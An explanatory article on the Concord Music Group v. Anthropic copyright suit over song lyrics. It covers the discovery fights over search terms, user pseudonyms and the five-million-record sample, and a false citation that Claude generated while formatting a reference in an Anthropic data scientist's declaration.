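# Concord v. Anthropic: the discovery disputes and the false citation produced with Claude

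## The lawsuit and what each side needed to prove

*Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* is a copyright lawsuit that a group of music publishers filed in a US federal court in Tennessee on 18 October 2023 against Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Music publishers own or control the rights to the words and tunes of songs, but not to recordings of them. The publishers say that Anthropic copied their lyrics to train Claude and that Claude gives those lyrics to users. Three years later, the court has still not decided whether Anthropic infringed their copyrights. The two sides spent much of that time disputing what evidence each had to show the other. In May 2025, during that dispute, a false citation was found in a declaration (a written statement of evidence made under penalty of perjury) by one of Anthropic's data scientists. A lawyer had produced the citation using Claude.

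Justia's copy of the court docket, *Concord Music Group, Inc. et al v. Anthropic PBC* (2024), lists eight plaintiffs: Concord Music Group, ABKCO Music and six Universal companies. Claims Journal (2025), carrying a Reuters report, put the number of songs in the suit at 500 or more, with the Beach Boys, Beyoncé and the Rolling Stones among the artists. By 2026 the number was 499.

Anthropic asked the Tennessee court to dismiss the case for lack of personal jurisdiction, meaning that the company had too little connection with the state for a court there to have power over it. Alternatively, it asked the court to move the case elsewhere. The publishers replied with many exhibits about Anthropic's ties to the state, including LinkedIn pages and a set of "TN Prompts" from an online dataset. Judge Waverly Crenshaw signed an opinion on 24 June 2024, and the case arrived in the Northern District of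 California two days later. District Judge Eumi Lee decides the claims there, and Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen handles the disputes over evidence for her.

### The claims

The publishers' main claim is direct infringement, meaning that they accuse Anthropic itself of the copying. They say it copied lyrics along with huge quantities of other text to train Claude, and that it also copies them when Claude prints the words of a song at a user's request.

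Two further claims, for secondary liability, treat the user as the infringer and hold Anthropic responsible for what the user did. Contributory infringement requires, roughly, that Anthropic knew of the infringement and contributed to it. Vicarious infringement requires that Anthropic made money from the infringement and failed to stop it when it could have. The last claim rests on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids removing copyright management information, such as the title, the songwriter's name or the copyright notice, while knowing that this will help hide infringement.

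Anthropic does not deny training on the lyrics. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), a summary on a site that tracks AI copyright suits, the company says it collected them in web text along with billions of other copyrighted works. Anthropic argues that this was fair use, a defence in US law that permits some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. Konnath's *Anthropic Pushes Fair Use Defense In Music Cos.' IP Fight* (2026) reports that the company compared Claude's learning to a person reading works and absorbing their themes. Anthropic also says that the publishers cannot claim harm to a market for training licences.

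For Claude's outputs, Anthropic instead argues that the person who types the prompt is the direct infringer, and that the publishers' own agents typed the prompts that produced many of the outputs at issue. It adds that it has long had guardrails meant to stop Claude from reproducing copyrighted text, and that it later strengthened them.

### Why the evidence mattered

Much of the dispute depends on how people use Claude, and each side had made claims about this that the other could not check. Anthropic said that asking Claude for lyrics was not a typical use. The publishers wanted to test this against records of real conversations, which Anthropic held. The publishers said that Claude "routinely reproduces, distributes, and displays" lyrics, a phrase the lawyer Barry Sookman quotes in an article on the March 2025 rulings. Anthropic wanted to know how often the publishers had tried to get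 lyrics and failed. Ten answers full of lyrics would be much stronger evidence for the publishers' claim if their investigators had typed twelve prompts than if they had typed two thousand.

The conversation records also mattered to the publishers' secondary liability claims, which sought to hold Anthropic responsible for infringement by its users. Judge Lee dismissed those claims in March 2025. According to *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a case note by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, the publishers had alleged only that unidentified users might prompt Claude for lyrics, which was not enough to establish infringement by anyone else. Records of other people asking for the same lyrics could fill that gap. The publishers' own tests could not easily do so, because an agent who asks for lyrics on behalf of their owner is unlikely to count as an infringer.

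The publishers rewrote the claims, and in October 2025 Judge Lee let them go ahead. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*, the firm's note on that later ruling, sets out what persuaded her:

- On knowledge, the publishers pointed to the guardrails. These let Anthropic analyse prompts and answers, and so, on the publishers' account, alerted it to particular cases of Claude giving out lyrics.
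- On profit, they alleged that Anthropic earns money when a user sends a request for lyrics and again when Claude generates the answer.
- On copyright information, they alleged that Anthropic deliberately chose an algorithm called Newspaper because it removed more of that information from the training text than other methods did.

The first point is uncomfortable for any AI company, because a system for catching infringement also generates evidence that the company knew about it. But at this stage a judge considers only whether the allegations are plausible. To prove them, the publishers needed documents and data that Anthropic held.

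### How discovery works

Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must give relevant evidence to the other before trial. The lawyers run most of it themselves. One side sends a request for production, which demands a described set of documents or data, or an interrogatory, which is a written question the other side must answer. The other side complies or objects. If it objects, the lawyers must talk and try in good faith to compromise. If that fails, they write a joint statement of both positions for the magistrate judge, who may hold a hearing before she issues an order.

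A dispute from autumn 2024 went through all of these steps. The publishers had sent Anthropic requests for production and interrogatories about "Claude", and had defined the word broadly. Anthropic objected that the definition took in irrelevant technologies. It also objected that the requests reached back to 2020, before work on Claude began and before Anthropic existed. The lawyers put both points in a joint submission and argued them at a virtual hearing on 21 November. Van Keulen ruled five days later, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Resolving Discovery Dispute* (2024), and gave "Claude" a definition in three parts:

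- Before the release of Claude 1, the word covers each earlier model that had the publishers' lyrics in its training data and that Anthropic used to train a public Claude model.
- Among released models, it covers Claude 1, Claude 2, Claude 2.1, the Claude 3 family (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
- Among models still in development, it covers those that have the lyrics in their training data and that Anthropic is using to train Claude models it has yet to release.

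So the publishers could ask about unreleased models, provided those models had some link to the publishers' songs. This condition was awkward because Anthropic was the party that could check whether a model's training data contained the lyrics, which was part of what the publishers were trying to find out.

Van Keulen excluded other companies' products from the definition, even those with Claude built in through its API, the interface that lets outside software send prompts to the model. She acknowledged that use of Claude through the API might still be relevant, and said the publishers could ask about it. She declined to set a general rule on dates. She said information from 2020 was not irrelevant merely because Anthropic preferred to start in 2022, but the company could raise the objection again in response to a particular request.

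### The limits on what a party can demand

Relevance is one of the two basic tests in Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, and it requires that the material bear on a claim or a defence. The unreleased prototypes passed because the publishers' complaint is about training, which covers any prototype that was trained on the lyrics and then used to develop Claude.

**Proportionality** means that the burden of producing material must be justified by the needs of the case. Anthropic argued in November 2024 that a broad view of relevance would place an immense burden on it. Van Keulen called the concern premature and would not decide in the abstract that a wide definition was too burdensome. She told Anthropic to look at each request in good faith first and object only if it found a burden. The issue arose again, more seriously, over the conversation records, where the two sides fought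 over statistics before the court settled on a sample of five million. It also arose over users' identities. Law360's *Concord Music Group, Inc. et al v. Anthropic PBC*, a legal news service's page on the case, records that on 7 August 2025 the judge refused to give the publishers the names of people who had used Claude to get lyrics, because she was not persuaded that the case needed personal information about outsiders.

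A **protective order** protects a party from harm that disclosure could cause. It can excuse the party from producing something, or let it hand over confidential material under limits, such as allowing only the other side's lawyers and experts to read it. A party can also ask the judge to seal confidential material in court filings. Van Keulen kept two documents from the November 2024 submission under seal after finding that she could rule without relying on the confidential parts. The publishers' main motion of 2026 was first made public with redactions, and a fuller version appeared six months later.

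**Work product** is material that a party prepares for a lawsuit, and the other side normally cannot demand it. Without this protection, each side could wait for its opponent to do the work. Here it mattered most for the publishers' tests of Claude. At a hearing on 16 December 2025, Anthropic asked for the prompts that the publishers' investigators had typed and Claude's answers. The publishers called this an overbroad third attempt to get through the protection. Their position was difficult because they also wanted to use some of those answers as evidence.

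### Where both suits stand

Early in the case, the publishers asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that binds a defendant while a case is still running. They wanted to stop Claude from giving out their lyrics and Anthropic from training on them (Complete Music Update, 2025). Anthropic settled the first request by agreeing to maintain guardrails, and the court approved that agreement in January 2025. Judge Lee refused the second in March 2025. She objected to the "enormous and seemingly ever-expanding scope" of the songs involved (quoted in Sookman) and found no evidence of irreparable harm. The publishers had not identified any licensing deal they had lost. She also declined to assume that a right to license lyrics for AI training exists while the fair use question remains open.

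In October 2025 the publishers tried to add a piracy claim, after a lawsuit by book authors had revealed that Anthropic downloaded pirated books. Judge Lee refused, according to *No Bartz II Judge Lee rejects Concord Music's request to amend complaint* (2025), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog about AI copyright cases. But she moved the end of fact discovery to 12 November 2025, about seven months after the original date.

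The publishers instead filed a second suit over the piracy claim on 28 January 2026. It seeks more than $3 billion over more than 20,000 songs. Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers File Fresh Anthropic AI Suit With Piracy Claim* (2026) notes that the suit also names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and co-founder Benjamin Mann as defendants.

The first suit, meanwhile, had reached summary judgment, where a party asks the judge to decide without a trial because the important facts are not in real dispute. On 23 March 2026 the publishers asked Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, both in training and in outputs, and that neither use was fair use, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). On 19 April the publishers told Anthropic that they no longer intended to pursue the contributory and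 vicarious claims, which they had needed two rounds of argument to get past a motion to dismiss. Anthropic filed its own summary judgment motion the next day. Concord Music Group (2026) and the other publishers say in a filing that they asked Anthropic to agree to a dismissal "with prejudice", which would bar them from bringing those claims again, and that Anthropic declined. Anthropic wanted a judgment on the claims instead.

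Judge Lee paused everything for 90 days because of these complications and the need to coordinate the related cases, including one that BMG, another music company, had filed against Anthropic in March. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee stays Concord Music v. Anthropic I 90 days* (2026) reports that the pause moved the summary judgment hearing from 15 July to 21 October.

At that all-day hearing, Judge Lee appeared open to the fair use defence and said that "mash-up" lyrics from Claude might qualify, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. She sounded less receptive at a second hearing on 30 October. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue. Neither hearing reliably predicts the result, but her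 complaint is striking given how long the parties had fought over records of outputs.

On 4 November she ruled in the second suit. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that she dismissed the publishers' claims against Anthropic and Amodei with leave to amend, so the publishers can revise and refile them. Despite the headline, the ruling probably did not end the whole suit, because the motions to dismiss were narrow. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026), Anthropic challenged only the DMCA claim and the claim about outputs, for which it said the publishers had not given a single example. Amodei challenged only the claim that he had personally infringed by torrenting (downloading through a file-sharing network). Neither motion challenged the claims against Anthropic itself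 over torrenting and training. In the first suit, the press had reported no ruling on summary judgment by early December 2026.

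## Searching and sampling the records of Claude conversations

The largest body of evidence in the first suit was Anthropic's store of real conversations with Claude. The parties fought over the records from 22 September 2023 to 22 March 2024, which cover about four weeks before the publishers sued and five months after. Each record is a prompt-output pair, meaning one message to Claude and Claude's answer. The exact number of records is under seal, but Chen (2025), in *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal*, put it at hundreds of millions. Chen is the Anthropic data scientist whose declaration contained the false citation.

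Nobody could read that many records. The lawyers searched them for particular words to find people asking for a particular song, and they drew a random sample to estimate how common such requests were.

### Search terms

In requests for production 50 and 51, the publishers asked for prompts and outputs related to song lyrics. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Music Publishers Disagree on Prompt Discovery Scope* (2025) reported that they wanted all such records, including those about songs outside the lawsuit, to test Anthropic's claim about typical use. They also read their complaint as covering more than the 500 songs it listed, which Anthropic disputed. Anthropic conceded that evidence of typical use "could be relevant", but said that searches this broad were technically infeasible.

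After several months of negotiation, the two sides still disagreed about six search terms. Magistrate Judge van Keulen of the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave her preliminary view on 11 March 2025, in *Order re Tentative Rulings and Setting Discovery Hearing*. She found Anthropic's account of the technical problems reasonable. She suggested using a statistical sample to learn whether lyric requests were typical, and warned that the results would be "good but decidedly not perfect".

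Anthropic had been running two kinds of search for the songs in the suit. A lyric string search finds records that contain a run of words from the song. A title proximity search finds records with the song's title near a word such as "lyrics". Van Keulen called this approach "not unreasonable", though perhaps insufficient, and sent the lawyers back to adjust it.

Titles were the hard part. For 183 of the 500 songs, the title included words so common that it was nearly useless as a search term. One of the songs is called "With You", and Anthropic's search index leaves out "you" by default, along with words like "me" and "the". The parties managed to agree on searches for these songs. They could not agree on the other 317, whose titles were distinctive enough to search for directly. (The judge's guess at an example was "Uptown Funk".)

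The publishers wanted every record that contained both "lyrics" and the song's title, however far apart. Anthropic wanted only those in which the two were within five words of each other. The publishers' rule would include irrelevant records, for example if someone planning a wedding listed "Uptown Funk" in a playlist and mentioned the lyrics of another song three paragraphs later. Anthropic's rule would miss a plain request such as "I need the lyrics for a school karaoke night on Friday, the song is Uptown Funk", because the title comes eleven words after "lyrics".

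Van Keulen ruled on 25 March in the *Order Resolving Discovery Disputes* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). She thought the publishers' rule was too broad but accepted that Anthropic's would miss relevant records. She ordered a limit of 20 words, a compromise the publishers had offered at the hearing a week earlier.

The targeted searches eventually produced about 15,000 records. At a hearing in October 2025, Anthropic's counsel described them as every record from the six months that contained words like "song" or "lyrics". The publishers corrected this in Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025), explaining that the searches had looked for the titles and lyrics of specific songs in the suit.

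The publishers planned to use these records as evidence that outside users had obtained their lyrics. A targeted search works well for that purpose, but it is a poor measure of how often this happened, because the search terms determined which records were found. The set probably also leans towards cases where Claude gave the lyrics. When a user asked in unusual words, the lyric string search could still find the answer if Claude complied, but there might be nothing for either search to match if Claude refused.

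### Users' names and confidentiality

The publishers also wanted the usernames and email addresses attached to the records. They said that Anthropic might blame its users for any infringement, and the publishers would then need to know who those users were. The users' older conversations might contain further evidence, and their subscriptions might be relevant to damages. The publishers also needed to separate outsiders' prompts from those of Anthropic's staff and the publishers' own investigators.

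Anthropic did not claim that the information was irrelevant. It relied on the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that restricts what online services may disclose about their users' communications, and on the users' privacy. Van Keulen left the question about the statute open and weighed privacy against need. She rejected the publishers' argument that users have no privacy interest because Anthropic tells them it "may" share some of their data. But she agreed that the publishers had to be able to tell the groups apart. Her order of 25 March therefore treated them differently:

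- Anthropic had to reveal the usernames and emails of its own employees and agents, and those attached to any prompts it knew to be the publishers'.
- It could replace everyone else's details with pseudonyms, provided that each pseudonym stayed linked to that person's prompts and outputs.
- It had to keep a key that could reverse the pseudonyms until the lawsuit ended.

The publishers could therefore see that one person had asked for lyrics forty times, but not who that person was. The key made it possible to identify someone later if the publishers could show a need, though their attempt in August 2025 failed.

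The parties also disputed who on the publishers' side could see the material. Anthropic had marked all 9,418 records it had produced by then, and various figures on how much people used Claude, as "Highly Confidential—Attorneys' Eyes Only", the strictest label available. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025), dated 23 May, van Keulen found this excessive. She lowered the conversation records to "Confidential" and let Anthropic apply that label to all of them at once, since nobody could realistically check millions of records for private details. She warned, however, that the label alone would not justify sealing a record that Anthropic filed in court.

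Most of the usage figures also moved down to "Confidential", but Anthropic could keep the strictest label on its detailed breakdown of query counts, which the judge accepted as commercially sensitive.

### The sample size formula

The order of 25 March also required Anthropic to produce a "statistically significant sample" of the whole dataset. Chen pointed out in a footnote that statisticians use this phrase for test results, and took the judge to mean a representative sample, large enough to estimate how often users sought lyrics. Van Keulen required the sample to include records from before and after the lawsuit began, and to keep each answer with its prompt. She also barred Anthropic from later arguing that the sample misrepresented the six months. She left the size to the parties, who failed to agree.

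Chen's declaration relied on a standard formula for very large datasets:

n = Z²(1 − p) / (E²p)

- **n** is the number of records to draw.
- **Z** depends on the level of confidence. For 95% confidence it is 1.96, which means that if someone drew a great many samples in the same way, about 95 in 100 would give an estimate within the stated margin of the truth.
- **p** is the expected prevalence, here the share of all prompt-output pairs in which a user asks for song lyrics.
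- **E** is the relative margin of error, the uncertainty as a proportion of the estimate itself. If p is 0.006% and E is 25%, the estimate may be off by 0.0015 percentage points in either direction.

The formula above comes from the standard error of the share found in a random sample of n records, which is √(p(1 − p)/n). Multiplying this by Z gives the margin of error, dividing by p makes that margin relative, and solving for n gives the formula.

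Both sides used 95% confidence and a prevalence of 0.006%, or 0.00006. Z² is 3.8416 and (1 − p)/p is about 16,666, so the top line divided by p comes to about 64,023. What remains is to divide by E²:

- With a 25% margin, E² is 0.0625 and n is 1,024,365.
- With an 11.3% margin, E² is 0.012769 and n is about 5.01 million.
- With a 5% margin, E² is 0.0025 and n is about 25.6 million.

Cutting the margin from 25% to 5% therefore makes the sample 25 times as large. When p is this small, precision depends almost entirely on how many lyric requests the sample contains. The sample has to include millions of other records only because lyric requests are so rare.

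The formula does not include the size of the full dataset, so Anthropic could fairly reject any complaint that one million records was too small a fraction of the total. A random sample of five million gives nearly the same precision whether it comes from 500 million records or five billion.

### One million or 24.5 million

Anthropic proposed a sample of one million records, and the publishers proposed 24.5 million. Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025) gives both sides' reasons. The publishers' number is slightly below the 25.6 million that the formula gives for a 5% margin. They may have applied the usual correction for a finite dataset, which slightly reduces the required sample when it is a noticeable fraction of the whole. A total of about 570 million records would account for the difference and fits "hundreds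 of millions", but this is a guess from the arithmetic.

The table below compares the proposals with the judge's eventual order, assuming a true prevalence of 0.006%. The last column gives the expected number of lyric requests, with the 95% margin.

| | Records | Relative margin | Expected lyric requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's proposal | 1 million | about 25% | 60, give or take 15 |
| The court's order | 5 million | about 11.3% | 300, give or take 34 |
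| The publishers' proposal | 24.5 million | about 5% | 1,470, give or take 75 |

Nobody had measured the 0.006% rate. Chen first suggested that, without a pilot sample, 0.01% would be a reasonable rate to assume for a rare event. She then used 0.006% to show that about one million records would be enough even if requests were rarer still. She based her claim that they were rare on a manual review of some records during the negotiations over search terms. The publishers accepted the 0.006% figure only for the sake of argument, to calculate a sample size.

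The assumed prevalence may be far off. Anthropic quoted the publishers' amended complaint, which alleged that "literally millions" of the records contain the word "lyric". Even two million out of a billion would be 0.2%, more than thirty times the assumed prevalence. Many of those records could be other things, such as people asking for help with their own songs, so the true prevalence will depend heavily on what counts as a request for lyrics. An error in the assumed figure would not make the sample unusable, though. If requests were more common than assumed, the sample would contain more of them and the estimate would be more precise than planned.

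The publishers' best argument was that they wanted to count several things, some much rarer than lyric requests in general. A type of request one tenth as common would appear about six times in one million records, too few for a reliable estimate, and about 30 times in five million. Their example was weaker. They said a small sample could miss cases like an Anthropic founder using Claude to look up the publishers' lyrics, but a random sample of any practical size would probably miss a particular conversation. Even a sample of 24.5 million records from a dataset of 500 million would have only a 5% chance of including it, so finding a known person's prompts requires searching for them.

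Anthropic replied that the publishers were contradicting themselves, since they had accused it of enabling infringement on a massive scale but now treated lyric requests as very rare. The argument has some merit, but the low prevalence was Anthropic's own estimate. Anthropic also objected to the burden of a larger sample. Chen argued that the effort of analysing it would outweigh any gain in precision, and that statisticians consider needlessly large samples an unethical waste of resources.

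Anthropic had the better case on the choice of dates. The publishers wanted records from fixed calendar days before and after they sued. Chen objected that those days might contain the wrong mix of weekdays and weekends, or coincide with a product update or marketing campaign. Claude's user base was also changing quickly. Days close to the filing would be especially unusual, because the publishers' own investigators might have been testing Claude then. Anthropic proposed to draw records at random from all six months, so that each had the same chance of selection.

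### The order for five million records

Van Keulen questioned both experts at a hearing on 13 May 2025. Buchan, the publishers' expert, accepted margins of error from 5% to 25%, and Chen accepted 10% to 50%. In her order of 23 May, the judge chose about 11.3%, near the strict end of the range both accepted. She probably settled on five million records first because it was a round number, since the formula gives a margin of 11.3% for that many. Because of the false citation, she also struck paragraph 9 of Chen's declaration, which defended the 25% margin, and found the declaration less credible.

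Anthropic had until 14 July to produce the five million pairs. Half had to be chosen at random from 22 September to 18 October 2023, the day the publishers sued, and half at random from 19 October 2023 to 22 March 2024. This removed most of Chen's objections to fixed days, but she had asked for a sample spread evenly across six months.

The split is useful for comparing how people used Claude before and after the lawsuit. If traffic and lyric requests were spread evenly over the 183 days, Anthropic's one million records would have contained only about nine lyric requests from before the suit. The sample the judge ordered would contain about 150 from each period.

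The first 2.5 million records come from the 27 days before the lawsuit, about 93,000 a day, and the second 2.5 million from the 156 days after it, about 16,000 a day. This difference makes it harder to estimate the share of lyric requests over the whole six months, a problem that van Keulen did not discuss in her order. Dividing the number of lyric requests by five million will give the first four weeks far too much weight, unless Claude was used nearly six times as much then.

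Suppose lyric requests made up 0.01% of records before the suit and 0.005% afterwards. The raw sample would give 0.0075%. If daily traffic were even, the true figure for the six months would be about 0.0057%, making the raw figure nearly a third too high. Estimating the rate in each period separately and weighting each estimate by that period's share of all the records would correct this. The calculation requires the total number of records in each period, which Anthropic has.

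Reweighting also reduces precision somewhat. Each half has a margin of about 16%, or 150 requests give or take 24. If traffic were split evenly between the two periods, the combined estimate would have a margin of about 14%, wider than the 11.3% the judge had in mind. If most of the traffic came in the later period, the margin would be closer to 16%. The March order bars Anthropic from arguing that the sample is unrepresentative, but the company could presumably still insist on the right weights.

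The sample may also include the publishers' own tests. Half of it comes from the four weeks before they sued, when their investigators may have been asking Claude for lyrics. Only about 150 requests for lyrics were expected in that half, so a few dozen test prompts would noticeably inflate the count. In October 2025, during the argument over guardrails, van Keulen ordered the publishers to disclose how many of their own prompts were in the sample. Those prompts could then at least be subtracted from the total.

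### No published prevalence

Neither the redacted summary judgment motion that the publishers filed in March 2026 nor press coverage of it appears to give a measured prevalence. According to PayAuthors, fuller public versions of both sides' motions followed on 22 September, and those may include a figure.

The publishers instead relied on examples. Music Business Worldwide's *UMG, Concord, and ABKCO file new motion* (2026) reports that they cited Anthropic's records of Claude giving users the publishers' lyrics in answer to requests for translations, guitar chords and homework help. They said that in many cases the user had not asked for the lyrics. If so, the prevalence that the experts had argued over would understate how often Claude gave out lyrics, because it counts only requests for them.

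The publishers' legal argument also gives them little need to measure how often Claude copies lyrics. In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), they argue that Claude's answers to their own investigators are enough to prove infringement. On fair use, they say they need only show that the market for lyrics would suffer if such copying became widespread, however common it is now. A low measured rate would be more useful to Anthropic, because it would support the company's claim about typical use.

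## The false citation in the data scientist's declaration

Anthropic's offer of one million records depended on the judge accepting an estimate that could be off by 25% in either direction. Olivia Chen defended that margin in paragraph 9 of her declaration, dated 30 April 2025. She wrote that statisticians widely accept a 25% relative margin of error for extremely rare events, and that peer-reviewed research "extensively" supports it.

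Footnote 3 listed three sources for this. One was the protocol for a trial in India to help oral cancer patients quit tobacco, and another was a company's data report on a waterway. Chen presumably cited these two as examples of studies that used such a margin. Only the third source looked like work by statisticians about statistics, and the footnote gave a false title and false authors for it.

### The citation and the real article

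The footnote links to a real article, McGrath and Burke's *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, which appeared as a preprint in 2021 and in the journal *The American Statistician* in 2024. The table compares it with the citation Anthropic filed.

| | As filed | The real article | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Julien Dutant and Julia Staffel | Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke | Wrong |
| Title | A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data | Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events | Wrong |
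| Journal | The American Statistician | The American Statistician | Right |
| Volume and pages | 78, 437–449 | 78, 437–449 | Right |
| Year | 2024 | 2024 | Right |
| Link | Leads to the real article | | Right |

Dutant and Staffel are real academics, but they are philosophers. Nobody has written an article with the title in the footnote.

### The hearing of 13 May

Matthew Oppenheim, the publishers' lawyer, raised the problem at the start of a hearing about the sample and other discovery disputes. Law360's *Did AI Co. Anthropic's Expert Cite AI-Hallucinated Study?* (2025) reports that his team had found it within the past day. Dutant had confirmed in writing that he had never worked with Staffel, and the journal had confirmed that the study did not exist. Oppenheim called the citation "a complete fabrication".

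He thought Chen had probably used Claude "to develop her argument and authority to support it", as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Did Anthropic's own AI generate a 'hallucination' in legal defense*, but he did not accuse her of inventing the citation on purpose. He wanted Magistrate Judge van Keulen to strike, or disregard, the whole declaration and to consider sanctions against Anthropic's lawyers at Latham & Watkins. He also asked her to question Chen immediately, before those lawyers could speak to Chen.

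Judge van Keulen declined to question Chen. Sarang Damle of Latham complained that Oppenheim was "sandbagging" his side by raising the matter without warning. Damle looked up the footnote during the hearing and suggested that the study might be real and only the authors' names wrong, which was close to the truth. Van Keulen gave Anthropic two days to explain and ordered the company, Chen and the lawyers to preserve every document about the declaration. She then heard the argument over sampling, but warned that there was "a world of difference" between an ordinary citation error and a hallucination, which is false but plausible content generated by a language model.

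The publishers' suspicion was reasonable, even though the link worked. Anyone who followed it found an article with a different title and different authors, and a wholly invented reference can look the same. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, describe an earlier audit in which they flagged thousands of suspected fabrications in published papers, with invented titles attached to the identifiers of unrelated articles. In this case, however, the linked article dealt with exactly the point in dispute, which was how large a margin of error to accept when counting rare events.

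### Latham's explanation

Ivana Dukanovic, an associate at Latham, took responsibility on 15 May. In her account, Dukanovic (2025), in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365*, the error happened as follows:

1. A Latham associate used Google to look for further support for Chen's testimony and found McGrath and Burke's article.
2. Dukanovic gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted legal citation.
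3. Claude returned the correct journal, year and link with a false title and false authors.
4. Latham's team opened the link, checked that the article supported Chen's statement, and corrected the volume and page numbers. They did not notice the title or the authors.

The last step is the hardest to understand, because somebody opened the article and corrected the numbers in the citation without correcting the two wrong names and wrong title at its start.

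The check also missed two smaller errors from the same formatting. Footnote 2 gave the title of a Penn State statistics page as "Sample Size Estimation" instead of "Computing Necessary Sample Size". Footnote 3 credited the waterway report to "Lower Windward Environmental LLC" instead of Windward Environmental LLC, probably because the report's title begins with "Lower Duwamish Waterway". Dukanovic called the main error "embarrassing and unintentional" and said that Latham had added further levels of review.

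The most important fact for Chen is that the article existed, and a person found it before anyone asked Claude to do anything. According to Dukanovic, Chen read it before she filed her declaration and again before the hearing, and based her opinion on what she already knew about rare events. Many readers will have thought otherwise, because *Lawyer admits 'embarrassing' mistake after Anthropic's Claude made up a source* (Dyos, 2025), a report in *Fortune*, said that Anthropic's attorney had admitted to using "an imagined source". *Seemingly Nonexistent Citation in Anthropic Expert's Declaration* (2025), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reported the citation as apparently non-existent and added Latham's explanation to its headline the same day.

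Still, Dukanovic's phrase "honest citation mistake" understates the error. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes references to nonexistent papers from references that give corrupted details of real ones, and Chen's footnote was the second kind. But Topaz and colleagues would have classified it as a fabrication, because they count a reference as fabricated if its title matches no known paper.

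### The publishers' reply

In Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Response to Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025), filed on 16 May, the publishers objected that everything known about how Chen had worked came from her lawyer. They called this hearsay, a second-hand account that courts generally do not accept as evidence. They still wanted to know how far Chen herself had used Claude and whether she had relied on the false information. They again asked van Keulen to strike the whole declaration, and said Latham had broken Judge Lee's rule on AI in court filings.

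They also argued that the real article did not support Chen, because it recommends a range of 10% to 50%, while Chen had presented 25% as a settled standard.

They were partly right. McGrath and Burke recommend margins between 10% and 50%, so 25% is acceptable by their standard. But they give it no special status, and they write that a margin "cannot be rigidly prescribed" because the precision needed depends on the study. Their main table covers margins of 20% and 30% but not 25%. The article therefore supports Chen's choice of 25%, but not her claim that statisticians have widely agreed on it.

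The paper gives less support to the publishers' own proposal. Their 5% margin is outside the recommended range, and McGrath and Burke warn that margins close to zero require excessively large samples and give more precision than many studies need.

### How a model produces a false reference

A language model writes a citation, like any other text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by predicting what is likely to come next. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as a basic cause of hallucination, because the training favours plausible text over accurate text. Later training on human ratings can make the problem worse if it penalises "I don't know". For a famous paper, the correct authors are also the likely ones, because the training text repeats them many times. For an obscure paper, the training text may contain little about who wrote it,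 but the citation format still requires names.

Language models get some parts of a citation right more often than others. Topaz and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked 26 models to supply it without web search. In 7,581 answers, the model named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it. The journal was correct in 97% of these answers and the year in 96%, but the author list in only 52%. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) tested citations on computer science topics and also found that authors were the least accurate field for every model. False authors can also be very plausible. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a check of references in computing education research, found a reference with the right title, venue and identifier that credited prominent researchers in the field who had not written the paper.

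Claude's error in April 2025 only partly fits this pattern. Claude got the journal and year right and the authors wrong, but it also got the title wrong. In Topaz and colleagues' test, models that misstated the authors had usually kept the first author and invented the rest. Those models also had a harder task, because they had to come up with a paper, whereas Dukanovic had supplied a link to one.

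Dukanovic did not say whether Claude opened the link. The publishers asked how Claude could have ignored the article's details if Latham had given them to it. Claude probably never had those details and worked from the link alone. The text of the link includes the year 2024 and the journal's ISSN, 00031305, a serial number that identifies a periodical. A model could work out the journal and the year from that, but not the title, authors, volume or pages. Claude got the journal and year right but the title and authors wrong, and Latham had to correct the volume and pages.

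It is not proof, because a model with access to a source can still cite it inaccurately. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that even a model connected to a database can corrupt the details while processing the search results. The conversation with Claude would probably settle the question, but Dukanovic attached only the article to her declaration.

Newer models do better but are still unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in Topaz and colleagues' test, with every field correct in 54.6% of its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 responded 52.1% of the time that it could not give reliable details, instead of supplying a reference. That would also have been the right response to Dukanovic if Claude could not read the page.

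### The order of 23 May

Van Keulen, of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, addressed the citation in the order that set the sample at five million records. She called it "a plain and simple AI hallucination", but found it less serious than it had first appeared because the article existed, the link was correct and a person had found the source with Google. She therefore rejected the publishers' comparison with *Kohls v. Ellison*, a Minnesota case from January 2025 in which the judge wrote about experts and lawyers who "abdicate their independent judgment" to AI.

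The human check troubled her more. She wrote that it was "not clear" how a completely different title could have survived a manual review.

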